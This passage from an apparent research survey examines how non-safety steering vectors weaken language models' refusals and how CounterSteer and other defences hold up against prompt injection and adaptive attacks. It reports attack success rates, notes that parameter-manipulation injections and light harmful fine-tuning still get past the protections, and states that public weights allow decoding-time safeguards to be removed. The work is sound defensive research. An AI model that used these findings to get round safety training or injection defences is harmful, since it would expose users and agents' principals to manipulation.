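Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, which can weaken the models' safety training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two steering vectors from harmless data. One made models more compliant, to reduce needless refusals, and the other made them write in JSON, a structured data format. They added the vectors to Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B, and tested the steered models on 400 harmful requests.

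Even without a jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% and lowered its rate of refusing harmless requests from 2% to 0%. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% and the share of its responses in valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

Steering also helped adaptive attackers, who could query the steered model but not control the steering vector. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 2 for three automated attacks.

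| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |

The 14-point rise to 34% amounts to seven requests out of 50, and the JSON vector's effect in the two smaller tests amounts to two or three requests. The results on 400 requests are more reliable, and all the changes go in the same direction.

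Both vectors weaken refusals, which is more surprising for the formatting vector than for the compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues found that both changed the next-token probabilities most at the start of the response, where shallow safety training has most of its effect. A response that begins with an opening brace can't begin with an apology, as refusals usually do. They also report that about 60% of harmful prompts moved to the harmless side of a boundary in a map of the model's activations, but this is weaker evidence because the map reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

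In a preliminary experiment, including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector reduced the damage and kept the benefit for ordinary requests. A gate that turns compliance steering off for harmful requests might also help.

Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened a model's safety. The specialist models that Chawla and colleagues tried to repair with ALIGNBEAM are another example. In other work cited by Xiong and colleagues, DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair and shifted it to responses with the opposite meaning, even when the aim was to teach refusal.

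Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model much easier to jailbreak, though. In the InferAligner study, models tuned from Llama 2 chat on specialist data still resisted at least 97% of jailbreak prompts. Xiong and colleagues tested only steering. To find out whether steering or fine-tuning weakens resistance more, researchers would have to use both for the same purpose, such as producing valid JSON, adjust them until they work equally well, and then try to jailbreak both models.

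### CounterSteer and adaptive attackers

The most thorough adaptive test of steering here concerns prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking. An AI agent reads a web page or an email in which someone has planted instructions, and may follow them as if they came from its user. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, finds a direction in the activations that makes a model treat text as an instruction, and subtracts it wherever the model reads text returned by a tool:

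h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α is the strength. The division keeps the activation at its original length. The system has no gate that an attacker could bypass, because it steers all such text whether or not it looks suspicious.

CounterSteer reduced the rate of successful attacks on five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with fixed attacks. The agents kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks. An adaptive attacker that rewrote each planted instruction over several rounds succeeded more often than the fixed attacks. Its success rate was 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67% and 73% without CounterSteer.

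Adaptation contributed little to these remaining successes. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's unrevised texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, and rewriting them added only 2.8 points. Even attackers who had the exact vector and could optimize against it succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret.

CounterSteer did much worse against one type of attack, parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the call its user wanted but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different account number. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases and counted a case as broken if any wording worked.

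| Defence on gpt-oss-20b | Fixed attacks (AgentDojo) | Cases broken, of 18 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 17 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 13 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | – | 1 | 0.2% |

Every inference-time defence that Russinovich tested with this search remained weak, including Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as untrusted in the prompt, and CachePrune, which deletes parts of the model's cache. CounterSteer more than halved the success rate per attempt, but the attacker still broke 13 of the 18 cases. The attacker broke only one case against SecAlign, which fine-tunes the weights with DPO.

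This is the clearest advantage for trained-in alignment in any of the jailbreak tests, plausibly because training can change how the model handles a manipulated detail at every stage. Russinovich could tell from the activations over the retrieved text whether the model would obey other injections, but parameter manipulation became detectable only when the model was writing the detail, so steering over the retrieved text comes too early. Steering during writing didn't remove the behaviour either, at least in the versions tested.

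SecAlign's advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks, because its training data included the kinds of wording used in the search. CounterSteer had a similar benefit, since the wordings came largely from the set used to fit its vector. However, it was fitted to commands that claim authority, and the most successful attacks were blandly worded corrections. The result covers only 18 cases from one type of attack on one model, so it can't support a general ranking. The two defences performed about equally against the adaptive attacker that rewrote its text over several rounds.

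### Who can switch the protection off

On a hosted service, users can't remove either kind of protection, because the weights and the decoding software are both on the provider's computers. If the weights are public, someone who downloads the model needs no skill or computation to remove decoding-time protection. They can run the model with ordinary software and leave out the reward model, the expert or the steering vector.

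Trained-in safety is part of the model's weights, so it protects against people who use the model unmodified, but not against those willing to do a little fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights and to 87.9% after six. Safety lasts longer with their fine-tuning objective, which limits how much the first few tokens of a response can change. This can help a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but an attacker who controls the training can choose not to use it.

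A developer could also publish a model with a constant steering vector built in as a bias term. The vector would then be on by default, as trained-in safety is, although anyone with the original weights could find and subtract it. InferAligner and CounterSteer can't be built in this way because they steer only some prompts or some parts of the text.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the person running the agent is the victim and wants to keep the defence on. Public weights help the attacker only by making it easier to search for an injection that works. CounterSteer's results against attackers who have the exact vector are encouraging.

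### Whether combining the two helps

Decoding-time defences often make safety-trained models more resistant to fixed attacks. SafeDecoding cut the average attack success rate on Llama 2 chat from 10% to 1%, and AdaSteer roughly doubled or tripled the share of attacks that three aligned models blocked. But ALIGNBEAM made a well-aligned model less safe against disguised requests, and steering a model for an unrelated purpose can undo part of its safety training. Best-of-N added almost no protection against adaptive attacks to a model trained with deliberative alignment.

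Combining a decoding-time defense with safety training helps more when the two fail on different prompts. If each lets through 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when their failures are independent, but 20% do when the same prompts defeat both. SafeDecoding and ordinary refusal training both rely on the opening of the response, so their failures are likely to overlap. Safety training that reaches later tokens should combine better with a method that acts on the prompt, because an attack would have to defeat them at different points.
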